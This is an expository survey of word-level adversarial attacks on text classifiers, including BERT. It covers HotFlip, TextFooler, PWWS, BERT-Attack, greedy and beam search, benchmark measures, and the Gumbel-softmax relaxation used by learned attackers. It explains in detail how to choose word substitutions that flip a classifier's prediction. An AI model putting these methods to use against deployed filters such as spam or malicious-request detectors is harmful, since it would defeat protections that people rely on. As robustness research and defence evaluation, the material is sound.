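# Learned attackers and greedy search for word-level adversarial examples: Gumbel-softmax networks and their rivals

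## Word-level adversarial examples and how attacks on text are judged

A word-level adversarial example is a text in which an attacker has replaced a few words so that a classifier changes its answer while a human reader does not. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. It scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model.

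Attackers find the replacements in two main ways. Greedy search runs many altered versions of each text through the victim model and keeps the changes that do the most damage. A learned attacker is a second neural network that is trained once and then picks positions and new words in a single pass. Some learned attackers depend on the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a differentiable approximation to drawing one item from a list at random.

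In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed a classifier's prediction on the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" by replacing "pleasing" with "satisfying". A reader would judge the two versions alike. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" would also change the prediction, but the result would not be an adversarial example because the new prediction would be correct.

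Attackers can also alter single letters or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial texts, concentrates on word substitution, on the grounds that spell-checkers often catch typos and that sentence rewrites succeed less often and change the meaning more. It was tested against four attacks, all from 2019 and 2020, so older attacks are still used as benchmarks.

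### Why the methods for images do not carry over

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word has to become a vector. The simplest is a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word it represents and 0 everywhere else. A word embedding is a much shorter list of real numbers, such as [0.23, −0.11, 0.76, ...] in Aalto University's *Embeddings and word representations*. Words with similar uses often have similar embeddings. The classifier stores the embeddings as rows of a matrix, and multiplying a word's one-hot vector by that matrix gives that word's embedding.

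Attacks on image classifiers exploit the fact that a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the loss J, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and computes the gradient of J with respect to every pixel. The attack then adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

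to the image x, which moves each pixel by the same small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration ε was 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier changed its answer although the picture looked the same. Many small changes add up: in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs.

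Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because an input that is 99.3% "good" and 0.7% "great" is not a word. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead made small changes to the word embeddings, which are continuous. But a point slightly away from the embedding of "good" matches no word, so nobody can type it into a review. They therefore offered the method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence against attackers. One version cut the error on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

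An attacker can still use the gradient as a guide and then substitute a real word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding lay most nearly in the direction the gradient indicated. They flipped the prediction on all 2,000 training reviews by changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 words. The results were often not English. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became a sentence beginning "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

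Another difficulty is mathematical, because a gradient describes how the loss behaves close to the original input, and another word may be far away. HotFlip uses the gradient anyway, as an estimate. It predicts the effect of replacing word a with word b as the derivative of the loss for b minus the derivative for a, so one forward and one backward pass through the victim model are enough to score every possible swap. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be close in embedding space and to have the same part of speech, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. The 100% of Papernot and colleagues comes from different data and a different limit on the number of changes, but the rules on which words may replace which probably explain most of the gap.

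Those rules substitute for a measure of how noticeable a change is, which text lacks. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as a changed input x′ that the model misclassifies, where the difference ρ(x, x′) from a correctly classified original x stays below a threshold. For images, ρ can be an ordinary geometric distance, but it is hard to define for text because inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

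### The size of the search

Most attacks deal with this by fixing a candidate set, the words that may replace a given word. TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), starts from up to 50 close synonyms for each word and drops those with a different part of speech. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the 500 most frequent words for every position, whether or not they were synonyms. A wider set makes it easier to flip the prediction but harder to keep the meaning, which is one reason researchers disagree about how to measure attacks fairly.

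With the candidates fixed, the attacker has to choose a combination. If a text has d words, the attacker changes exactly k of them, and each has m candidates, the number of possible texts is

C(d, k) · mᵏ

where C(d, k) counts the ways of choosing k positions out of d. For 2 changes in a 300-word review with 50 candidates per word, there are 44,850 pairs of positions and 2,500 pairs of substitutes, which makes about 112 million texts. A victim model that processed 1,000 texts a second would need 31 hours to go through them, for one review. With 5 changes the number is about 6 × 10¹⁸.

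Without a limit on the number of changes, each of the d words can stay or take any of its m substitutes, so the count becomes (m + 1)ᵈ − 1 (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). The count can be very large even when m is small. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) took substitutes from only the eight nearest neighbours of each word and filtered out those that read badly, but reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, still had a median of 10³¹ possible versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

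*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) treats choosing substitute words as an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Defenders who want such a proof have to cover all the combinations at once, which Jia and colleagues did by computing an upper bound on the loss over the whole set.

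### Access to the victim model

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and collect the outputs. In TextFooler's setting, those outputs include confidence scores. In the harder "hard-label" setting, which *PivotAttack* (2026) studies, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Usage of these terms varies somewhat. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) call one of the attacks in *destroR*, a benchmark for Bangla sentiment classifiers, grey-box because it ranks words by querying the model, but it uses neither gradients nor weights and so would be black-box by TextFooler's definition.

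A learned attacker may need different access to the victim model during training than during an attack. The Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues normally needs the victim's gradients to train its networks, but the trained networks can alter new texts without them.

### The measures

The success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the victim model's prediction changes, but papers differ on which texts to count. Ahmed and colleagues divide by the texts that the model originally classified correctly. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, including texts the model already had wrong. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, its accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is a success rate of 86.6% by the first method and 74.5% by the second.

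After-attack accuracy, the victim's accuracy on the attacked texts, avoids the ambiguity; lower means a stronger attack. If s is the success rate on originally correct texts, then

after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − s).

The results of Jin and colleagues against BERT show how the measures fit together. The success rates follow from their accuracy figures.

| Measure | Short film reviews (MR) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
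|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 20 | 215 |
| Original accuracy | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Success rate on originally correct texts | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Words changed | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| Queries per text | 166 | 1,134 |

A query is one evaluation of the victim model on one text. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for run time, which is reasonable for black-box attacks. It works less well for comparing attacks with different types of access to the model. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a detector for malicious web requests, warns against comparing the query count of a gradient-based attack with black-box budgets. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) averages over successful attacks only, which leaves out the queries spent on failed ones.

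Some studies fix a query budget instead. Against one of its victim models, *PivotAttack* had a success rate of 51.5% on the short MR reviews but 12.9% on the longer Yelp reviews, with 100 queries per text. Its victims also include large language models, which sometimes refuse to classify a text, and the study excludes those refusals from the count.

The share of words changed roughly indicates how visible an attack is. Many papers add a similarity score, which compares vectors that a separate model produces from the original and altered texts. Neither measure can replace human readers. Jin and colleagues gave native English speakers a mixture of original and altered texts to label, based on 100 test sentences per task. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the disagreements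 reflected real changes of meaning. For example, the premise that a kid is running implies that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running". An automatic success rate counts such a case as a successful attack, although the victim model may well be right to change its answer.

Adversarial examples transfer when they are made against one model and also fool another. Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot query the real target and has to make examples against a substitute. Jin and colleagues reported moderate transfer overall, but there was very little on long film reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled a convolutional network (CNN), compared with 90.9% of its ordinary test sample. Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where accuracies fell to between 49% and 68%. *SEP-Attack* (2026), designed for transfer, first replaces more words than its limit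 allows and then restores the original words that matter least.

### Searching for each text or training once

Search starts from nothing on every text. If an attack on one text costs c_search, an attack on N texts costs

N · c_search.

A learned attacker has a training cost T, which its owner pays before the first attack, and then a smaller cost c_learned for each text. The total is

T + N · c_learned.

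The two are equal when N · c_search = T + N · c_learned. Moving the terms in N to one side gives N · (c_search − c_learned) = T, and so the break-even number of texts is

N = T / (c_search − c_learned).

The learned attacker takes less total compute than search only above that number. If c_learned is not smaller than c_search, training an attacker never reduces the total.

Suppose that training is equivalent to a million queries and that the trained attacker then needs one query per text, to check the result. TextFooler took 1,134 queries per text on IMDB, so the learned attacker would break even after about 880 texts. On the short reviews, where the search took 166 queries, it would break even after about 6,060. Long texts therefore favour the learned attacker, at least if training takes the same amount of computation. Computing time on the same hardware is a safer unit for this comparison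 than queries, because a training step also includes a backward pass and an update of the attacker's own weights.

The formula compares the cost of attempts, not of successes. Yang and colleagues rate their own search method, Greedy Attack, as highest in success and low in efficiency, and Gumbel Attack as medium in success and high in efficiency. If the success rates are s_search and s_learned, the cost per successful example is the same for both when

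N = T / (c_search · s_learned / s_search − c_learned).

In the IMDB case, a learned attacker that succeeded on 50% of texts, compared with 90% for search, would need about 1,590 texts to break even rather than 880. Even this figure assumes that all flipped texts are equally useful, which is not true for someone who needs a particular review to get through.

The most obvious use that calls for large N is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to a classifier's training data to make it more robust. Yoo and colleagues note that speed can matter more than success rate for this purpose. But the classifier changes as it learns, and an attacker network trained against an earlier version may become less effective against a later one. If the developers have to retrain the attacker R times, total training rises from T to R · T, and the break-even point rises by the same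 factor.

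## Greedy search: score the positions, then try the substitutes

Greedy search makes one choice at a time instead of checking every combination of changes. Yang and colleagues derive their version, Greedy Attack, from a two-stage framework in which the attacker first decides where to change the text and then what to put there. Gumbel Attack, their learned attacker, uses the same two stages.

### The two stages

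Let x be a text of d words, of which the attacker may change k. The framework needs a neutral word w₀ that contributes nothing to the classification, such as the padding that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Masking a word means replacing it with w₀. Let Ỹ = 1 if altering the text changes the victim model's prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the first stage, the attacker looks for the masked text x̂ that is most likely to change the prediction:

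x̂ = arg max P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x), over all texts a that differ from x in at most k positions, each holding w₀.

In the second stage, the attacker keeps those positions and fills them with words from the candidate set W′:

x̃ = arg max P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x), over all texts a that match x everywhere else and hold words from W′ in the masked positions.

Separating the stages greatly reduces the number of texts to score. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of positions, and 500 candidates per position give 250,000 pairs of substitutes for each. Searching both together would require scoring about 20 billion texts, compared with 329,800 if the attacker chooses the positions first. But the attacker can miss good positions this way, because the best words to mask are not always the best words to replace. Masking "film" may have no effect on a review's score, while replacing it with "disaster" might flip the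 label.

Taken literally, Ỹ is a yes-or-no outcome, so positions would tie at zero whenever no single mask changes the prediction. A useful ranking needs a graded score. The natural choice is 1 minus the victim model's probability for the original class, which is close to what Yoo and colleagues use in their benchmark of search methods.

### Deriving Greedy Attack

Even 329,800 queries are too many for one review, and the number grows exponentially with k. Yang and colleagues therefore restate the first stage as a search for a probability distribution over positions. The attacker draws k positions independently from this distribution, possibly with repeats, and masks them. The best distribution is the one that gives the highest chance of changing the prediction.

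That chance can be split according to the first position drawn:

P(success) = Σᵢ P(first draw = i) · P(success | first draw = i)

Suppose the first draw is i. One option for the other k − 1 draws is to repeat i every time, which masks only that position. The best option must do at least as well. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the text with only position i masked and pᵢ is the probability of drawing i, then

best P(success) ≥ max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ · P(Ỹ = 1 | x₍ᵢ₎)

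The right-hand side is a lower bound that needs only d queries, one for each position. Yang and colleagues state that it is highest when pᵢ is proportional to P(Ỹ = 1 | x₍ᵢ₎). A weighted average is actually highest when all the weight is on the largest value, but the proportional rule ranks every position, which the algorithm needs to pick k of them.

The same argument applies to the second stage. The attacker scores each candidate substitute by its effect at one chosen position and ignores what changes at other positions might add.

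The algorithm follows directly:

1. Mask each of the d positions in turn and record the score.
2. Keep the k positions with the highest scores.
3. At the first of these, try every word in W′ and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Do the same at each remaining position.

The first step takes d queries and the substitutions take k · |W′|, where |W′| is the number of candidates, so the total is

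d + k · |W′|

For 400 positions, k = 2 and 500 candidates, that is 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 queries. With k = 5 it is 2,900.

The derivation only partly supports the algorithm, because the bound describes the effect of masking a single position. It justifies picking the best position but not the next k − 1, which might duplicate the first or matter only in combination with a word that ranked low.

In their word-level experiments, Yang and colleagues limited Greedy Attack's candidates to words whose GloVe embeddings were within a distance of 0.5 of the original word's. Some of the swaps are mild, such as "loved" to "beloved". But in another review "a fantastic cast" became "a unconvincing cast", which reverses the remark. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close.

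### Where scoring words singly fails

Consider the review "A great story, a superb cast and nice music". Suppose that either "great" or "superb" is enough for the victim model to classify it as positive, and that "nice" makes a small difference. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Masked words | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "great" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
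| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "nice" | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| "nice" and "great" | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With k = 2, Greedy Attack picks "nice" and one other word. At least one of "great" and "superb" remains, so the label stays positive whatever substitutes the attacker tries. Replacing both "great" and "superb" can flip the label, but each word scores as low as "story" or "music" when scored alone.

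Real classifiers can behave this way. Many convolutional networks for text use max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response across the text. If "great" and "superb" both activate the same filter, removing one leaves the other to produce nearly the same response.

Re-scoring the remaining words after each change partly fixes the problem. Once "great" has been replaced, masking "superb" lowers the probability to 0.10, so a new ranking puts "superb" first, while the original ranking would still have it level with "story". Re-scoring adds relatively few queries if the attacker repeats only the masking step. In the 400-word case, the total rises from 1,400 to 1,799. But re-scoring helps only after either "great" or "superb" has been replaced, and here the search would change "nice" first.

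Beam search deals with this by keeping the best b partly altered texts after each round, not just the best one, and trying further changes to all of them. The number b is called the beam width. With a beam width of 8, the search can keep all six content words of the example as first choices, so it would mask "great", then try "superb", and succeed. In a long review with hundreds of tied words, it could still drop both words.

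Yoo and colleagues describe a version of beam search that skips the masking step and tries every substitute at every position in each round. With b = 1, this is ordinary greedy search with full re-scoring. Making two changes to the 400-word review would take 399,500 queries, or about 1.8 million with a beam of 8. In both cases the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the number needed to rank the words once grows only in proportion to the length.

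### When greedy search has a guarantee

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when greedy search is provably close to the best possible attack. They let f(S) be the highest score that the attacker can give the target class by changing only the positions in the set S. The function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that for any sets X ⊆ Y and any position i outside Y,

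f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

In words, changing position i helps at least as much early in the attack as later. Allowing more positions never lowers f, because the attacker can leave the extra ones unchanged. For functions with both properties, a greedy search that adds the most useful position at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

Adding all k positions of the best solution would close the gap between the current score and the best score possible with k changes. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those positions would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

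This guarantee applies to the target class's score, so an attack can meet it and still fail. If the score starts at 0.05 and the best attack could raise it to 0.70, greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.46, which is too low to flip a two-class prediction.

The guarantee also requires re-scoring the positions after each change, which Greedy Attack does not do. If the attacker ranks the positions once and takes the top k, submodularity guarantees only 1/k of the best gain, because after one of those positions is changed, changing the others may add nothing. Even a search that re-scores usually keeps its earlier substitutes fixed, whereas computing f(S) exactly requires trying every combination of substitutes for the positions in S.

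Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified classifiers:

- **A convolutional network** without dropout (random switching-off of units) or softmax (the final step that turns scores into probabilities). Its filters must read separate, non-overlapping groups of words, its output weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only substitutions that do not lower any filter's response.
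- **A recurrent network**, which reads words in order, with a memory of just one number. Its weights on that memory and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave.

The theorem covers adding negative words to a max-pooling network, which has diminishing returns because a second word adds little once the first has activated the filter. Its conditions on the convolutional network exclude the "great" and "superb" example, where removing positive words has increasing returns because the output doesn't change until the last one is removed.

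Softmax can also break the property, even if every word contributes a fixed amount to the underlying score. Suppose the target class starts 4 units behind in a two-class problem and each replacement adds 2 to its score. The target's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so the second increase is almost four times as large as the first. Deeper models also add interactions between words. For example, the effect of changing "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

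In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked networks more complex than the ones in the theorems, including a recurrent network with 512 hidden units. They compared greedy search that changes one word at a time with a version that uses gradients to choose up to five words and then tries their substitutes in combination. With up to 20% of words changed, the combined version raised the success rate against a convolutional network from 28.4% to 45.4% on fake news, from 24.9% to 45.3% on spam and from 45.0% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews. It also took about a quarter of the time. This suggests that interactions between words matter, but the attacked network had 5% dropout switched on during the attack, which made its output noisy. Lei and colleagues think the noise partly explains the result, since it can hide the effect of a single change.

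### TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack

Later attacks kept the loop of ranking positions and trying substitutes, but most stop as soon as the prediction changes. They differ mainly in how they rank positions and where they find substitutes.

TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how far the probability of the correct class falls when each one is deleted. If deleting a word changes the prediction, its score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. TextFooler skips function words such as "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Its candidate substitutes come from embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push apart opposites, which plain GloVe often places close together. A separate model checks that the sentence has kept its meaning.

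Unlike Greedy Attack, TextFooler chooses the substitute that keeps the sentence closest in meaning when several candidates flip the prediction, even if another would lower the victim's confidence more. If no candidate flips the prediction, it takes the one that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word. Ranking the words takes one query per word, so on film reviews averaging 215 words it accounts for about a fifth of the 1,134 queries that Jin and colleagues needed against BERT and about two-fifths of the 524 they needed against a convolutional network.

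PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, reverses part of the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find the best substitute for every word, using synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. They also replace names with others of the same type, such as one place with another. Let ΔPᵢ be the fall in the correct class's probability when word i gives way to its best substitute, and let Sᵢ be the fall when an "unknown" marker takes its place. PWWS then makes the replacements in descending order of

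Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

where softmax(S)ᵢ is exp(Sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Sⱼ) over all words. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this weighting is mild. A word with S = 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a word with S = 0. The order therefore depends mostly on ΔP, which measures what a real substitute would do and not what masking would do.

Ren and colleagues compared this order with two simpler ones, using WordNet synonyms for all three. On IMDB reviews, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 86.55% to 10.00% when they replaced words in reading order, to 9.64% in order of S alone, and to 5.50% with PWWS. Ranking by S alone was thus hardly better than reading order. PWWS also replaced far fewer words, 3.81% compared with 14.38% for S alone and 15.06% for reading order.

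*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) instead takes its candidates from BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words from their context. For each vulnerable word, it uses BERT's top K predictions as substitutes. These usually fit the sentence, but they need not be synonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same gaps.

| Attack | How it ranks words | Where candidates come from | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
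| Greedy Attack | Effect of masking | Nearby GloVe embeddings | After k changes |
| TextFooler | Effect of deletion | Synonym-adjusted embeddings, with filters | When the prediction changes |
| PWWS | Effect of the best substitute, weighted by masking | WordNet synonyms and similar names | When the prediction changes |
| BERT-Attack | Effect of masking | BERT's predictions for the gap | When the prediction changes |

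TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, uses the same search component for PWWS and BERT-Attack, changing only the settings and the source of substitutes. Its developers warn that BERT-Attack is very slow and advise users to try fewer candidates.

### The benchmark of search methods

Each new attack tended to use its own candidates and filters, so a higher success rate did not show that its search was better. Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by running every search method on the same candidates with the same filters. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on Yelp reviews, short film reviews (MR) and SNLI. The candidates came from embeddings, WordNet or HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

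Two of the methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, are not greedy. Each keeps a population of 60 altered texts. The genetic algorithm changes the texts at random positions and combines the more successful ones, for up to 20 rounds. Particle swarm optimisation mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best in the whole population.

These are the results for BERT with WordNet candidates and no limit on queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

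| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 53.4% | 24 |
| PWWS ranking | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy, re-scored after each change | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
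| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On the long Yelp reviews, re-scoring raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points over ranking once by deletion, but took six times as many queries. Particle swarm raised it by almost 12 more points, but took 20 times as many queries as re-scored greedy search. On the short reviews, particle swarm did no better than beam search. Ranking only once also made the attacks more visible. Among the Yelp texts that every method attacked successfully, ranking by deletion changed 9.4% of words on average, compared with 4.8% for re-scored greedy search and 4.5% for beam search.

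The weakness of scoring words individually is clearest on the short reviews with HowNet candidates, where ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of texts and greedy search with re-scoring succeeded on 78.6%. PWWS, which ranks words by the effect of their substitutes, succeeded on 73.6% but needed almost as many queries as greedy search with re-scoring.

In other cases the candidates mattered far more than the search method. On Yelp, deletion ranking, which takes little computation, succeeded 91.9% of the time with HowNet candidates, while particle swarm succeeded only 47.2% of the time with the strictly filtered embedding candidates.

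Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and a single importance ranking for long texts or tight budgets. They found little reason to use the genetic algorithm, which took more queries than a beam of 8 in 11 of 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one. They also suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. The small gap between greedy and beam search is consistent with this, since a beam of 8 gained between 0.3 and 6.4 points over greedy search against BERT. But beam search is not guaranteed to find the optimum either, and the particle swarm results on Yelp show that greedy search missed many adversarial examples.

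### The attacks that recent papers use

Researchers still test defences mainly with these attacks. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, trained classifiers to limit how much a small change in the input can affect the output. They tested them with PWWS, TextFooler, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm. Under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 10.3% without a defence and 90.6% with theirs.

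In *S-GBT*, a follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) also limit how quickly the model's gradient can change. They argue that PWWS replaces words one at a time, while particle swarm can exploit interactions between replacements, so a defence has to control both effects. In their tests of a convolutional network on IMDB, however, PWWS lowered accuracy more than particle swarm did, to 0.6% compared with 1.4% without the defence, and to 80.3% compared with 92.3% with it. The attacks also used different candidate substitutes, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the search.

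The reported gains of this defence may also reflect how accuracy was measured. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. Their convolutional network can therefore score 88.6% under PWWS on Yahoo! Answers, a question-topic dataset, even though its ordinary accuracy is 63.3%. Together, these figures mean that it classifies about 56% of all texts correctly under attack. They list 66.2% for the 2025 defence, the same figure as in the earlier paper, which describes its test texts only as a random sample. If that figure covers all texts, the new defence did worse than the 2025 one on this test.

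Other recent work makes similar choices:

- Ahmed and colleagues compared their Bangla attacks with TextFooler and BAE, which also takes substitutes from a masked language model. BAE had a success rate of 54.2%.
- *RTD-Guard* used TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.
- *WADBERT* used TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE (which can also insert and merge words) and a gradient-based attack, A2T. TextFooler had the lowest success rate of the five.
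- *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify linked texts, relies mainly on rewrites by a large language model but adds TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and HotFlip because their changes are subtler.
- *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, includes TextFooler, a particle swarm attack and two attacks that alter characters. On one dataset TextFooler flipped more predictions than the character-based DeepWordBug, but far fewer of its successes survived a check that the correct label was still the same.

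None of the attacks named here is a learned attacker. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use neural networks trained to predict missing words, not to fool a particular classifier, and they still run a new search for every text. One reason is probably convenience, since TextAttack and similar libraries offer searches that run on any classifier without training an attacker first.

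## The Gumbel-softmax relaxation: how a choice of word gets a gradient

A learned attacker outputs a probability for every candidate word, and training adjusts those probabilities to make words that fool the victim model more likely. This training requires gradients, but the attacker has to pick one word, and that choice has no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the choice with a weighted blend of words during training, which gives the attacker a usable gradient.

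### Why picking a word gives no gradient

Suppose the attacker gives three candidate words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a random draw picks the second. If training raises the first probability to 0.601, the same draw will almost always still pick the second word, so the victim's output stays the same and the derivative is zero. The derivative is undefined only at the exact points where the choice switches to another word, as Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution*.

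The average over many draws does change smoothly. Let f(j) be the attack's score with word j in place, such as the probability that the victim gives to a wrong class. The expected score is

F = Σⱼ pⱼ · f(j)

which rises when probability moves towards better words. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, explain why differentiating single draws misses this. The change in F comes entirely from the rare draws in which the choice switches, and there the output jumps instead of sloping.

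Computing the exact gradient of F takes one query per candidate, or one per combination if the attacker fills several positions at once. That is far too many queries for a single training step.

### From Gumbel noise to a softmax

The solution starts with an exact way of drawing a word, the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate, the attacker draws a number uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the Gumbel noise

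gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

It then adds gⱼ to log pⱼ and picks the candidate with the highest total. This picks word j with probability exactly pⱼ.

The proof treats the draw as a race. The candidate with the highest total is also the one with the smallest value of

exp(−(log pⱼ + gⱼ)) = (−log uⱼ) / pⱼ

This quantity has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate pⱼ. Among several such events, the chance that event j comes first is its share of the total rate, which is pⱼ because the probabilities add up to 1.

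The trick separates the randomness from the quantities that training adjusts. Once the noise is fixed, the choice is an ordinary function of the probabilities, and the only obstacle left is taking the maximum. Maddison and colleagues, and independently Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the maximum with a softmax:

yⱼ = exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

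The result is a list of positive weights that add up to 1. As the temperature τ approaches 0, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Maddison and colleagues called the distribution of these weights "Concrete", from "continuous" and "discrete".

Here is one draw for the three candidates:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
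| Gumbel noise | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.31 | −0.10 | −2.60 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Word 2 has the highest total, so the Gumbel-max trick would pick it. It also has the largest weight at both temperatures, because dividing the totals by τ doesn't change their order. Rounding a relaxed draw to its largest weight therefore picks each word with exactly its assigned probability at any temperature. The temperature affects only the blend that the victim model receives during training and the resulting gradient.

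### Feeding a blend to the victim model

A text classifier can multiply its embedding matrix by any list of weights, not just a one-hot vector, which gives a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings:

e(y) = Σⱼ yⱼ · eⱼ

At τ = 0.5, the draw above gives a vector made of 40% of the first word's embedding and 60% of the second's. The gradient can then pass from the victim's output through this vector and its weights to the attacker's probabilities. Yang and colleagues use such blends for substitute words in Gumbel Attack, and Guo and colleagues use them as input to transformers.

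The attacker also has to choose which positions to change. Yang and colleagues relax this choice by blending each word xᵢ with the neutral padding word w₀:

(1 − Uᵢ) · xᵢ + Uᵢ · w₀

where Uᵢ = 0 leaves the word alone and Uᵢ = 1 masks it completely. A single Gumbel-softmax draw would select only one position. To select k of them, the attacker makes k independent draws C¹, ..., Cᵏ over the positions and takes the largest value at each one:

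Uᵢ = max(Cᵢ¹, ..., Cᵢᵏ)

For example, the draws (0.40, 0.60, 0.00) and (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) combine to give (0.90, 0.60, 0.02).

This method comes from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018). Their system, L2X, trains a network to pick the words that best account for a classifier's decision. Chen and Michael Jordan, who both worked on L2X, later helped develop Gumbel Attack, which looks for influential words to change.

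Independent draws can pick the same position twice. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two draws coincide 46% of the time, so the attacker often trains with fewer than k positions. After training, the network takes the k highest-ranked positions, which are always distinct. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) gives an example of the harm in L2X, which could have kept every word of a short review but made a selection that lowered the sentiment model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.52. Replacing only the sampling procedure improved on L2X by up to 1%.

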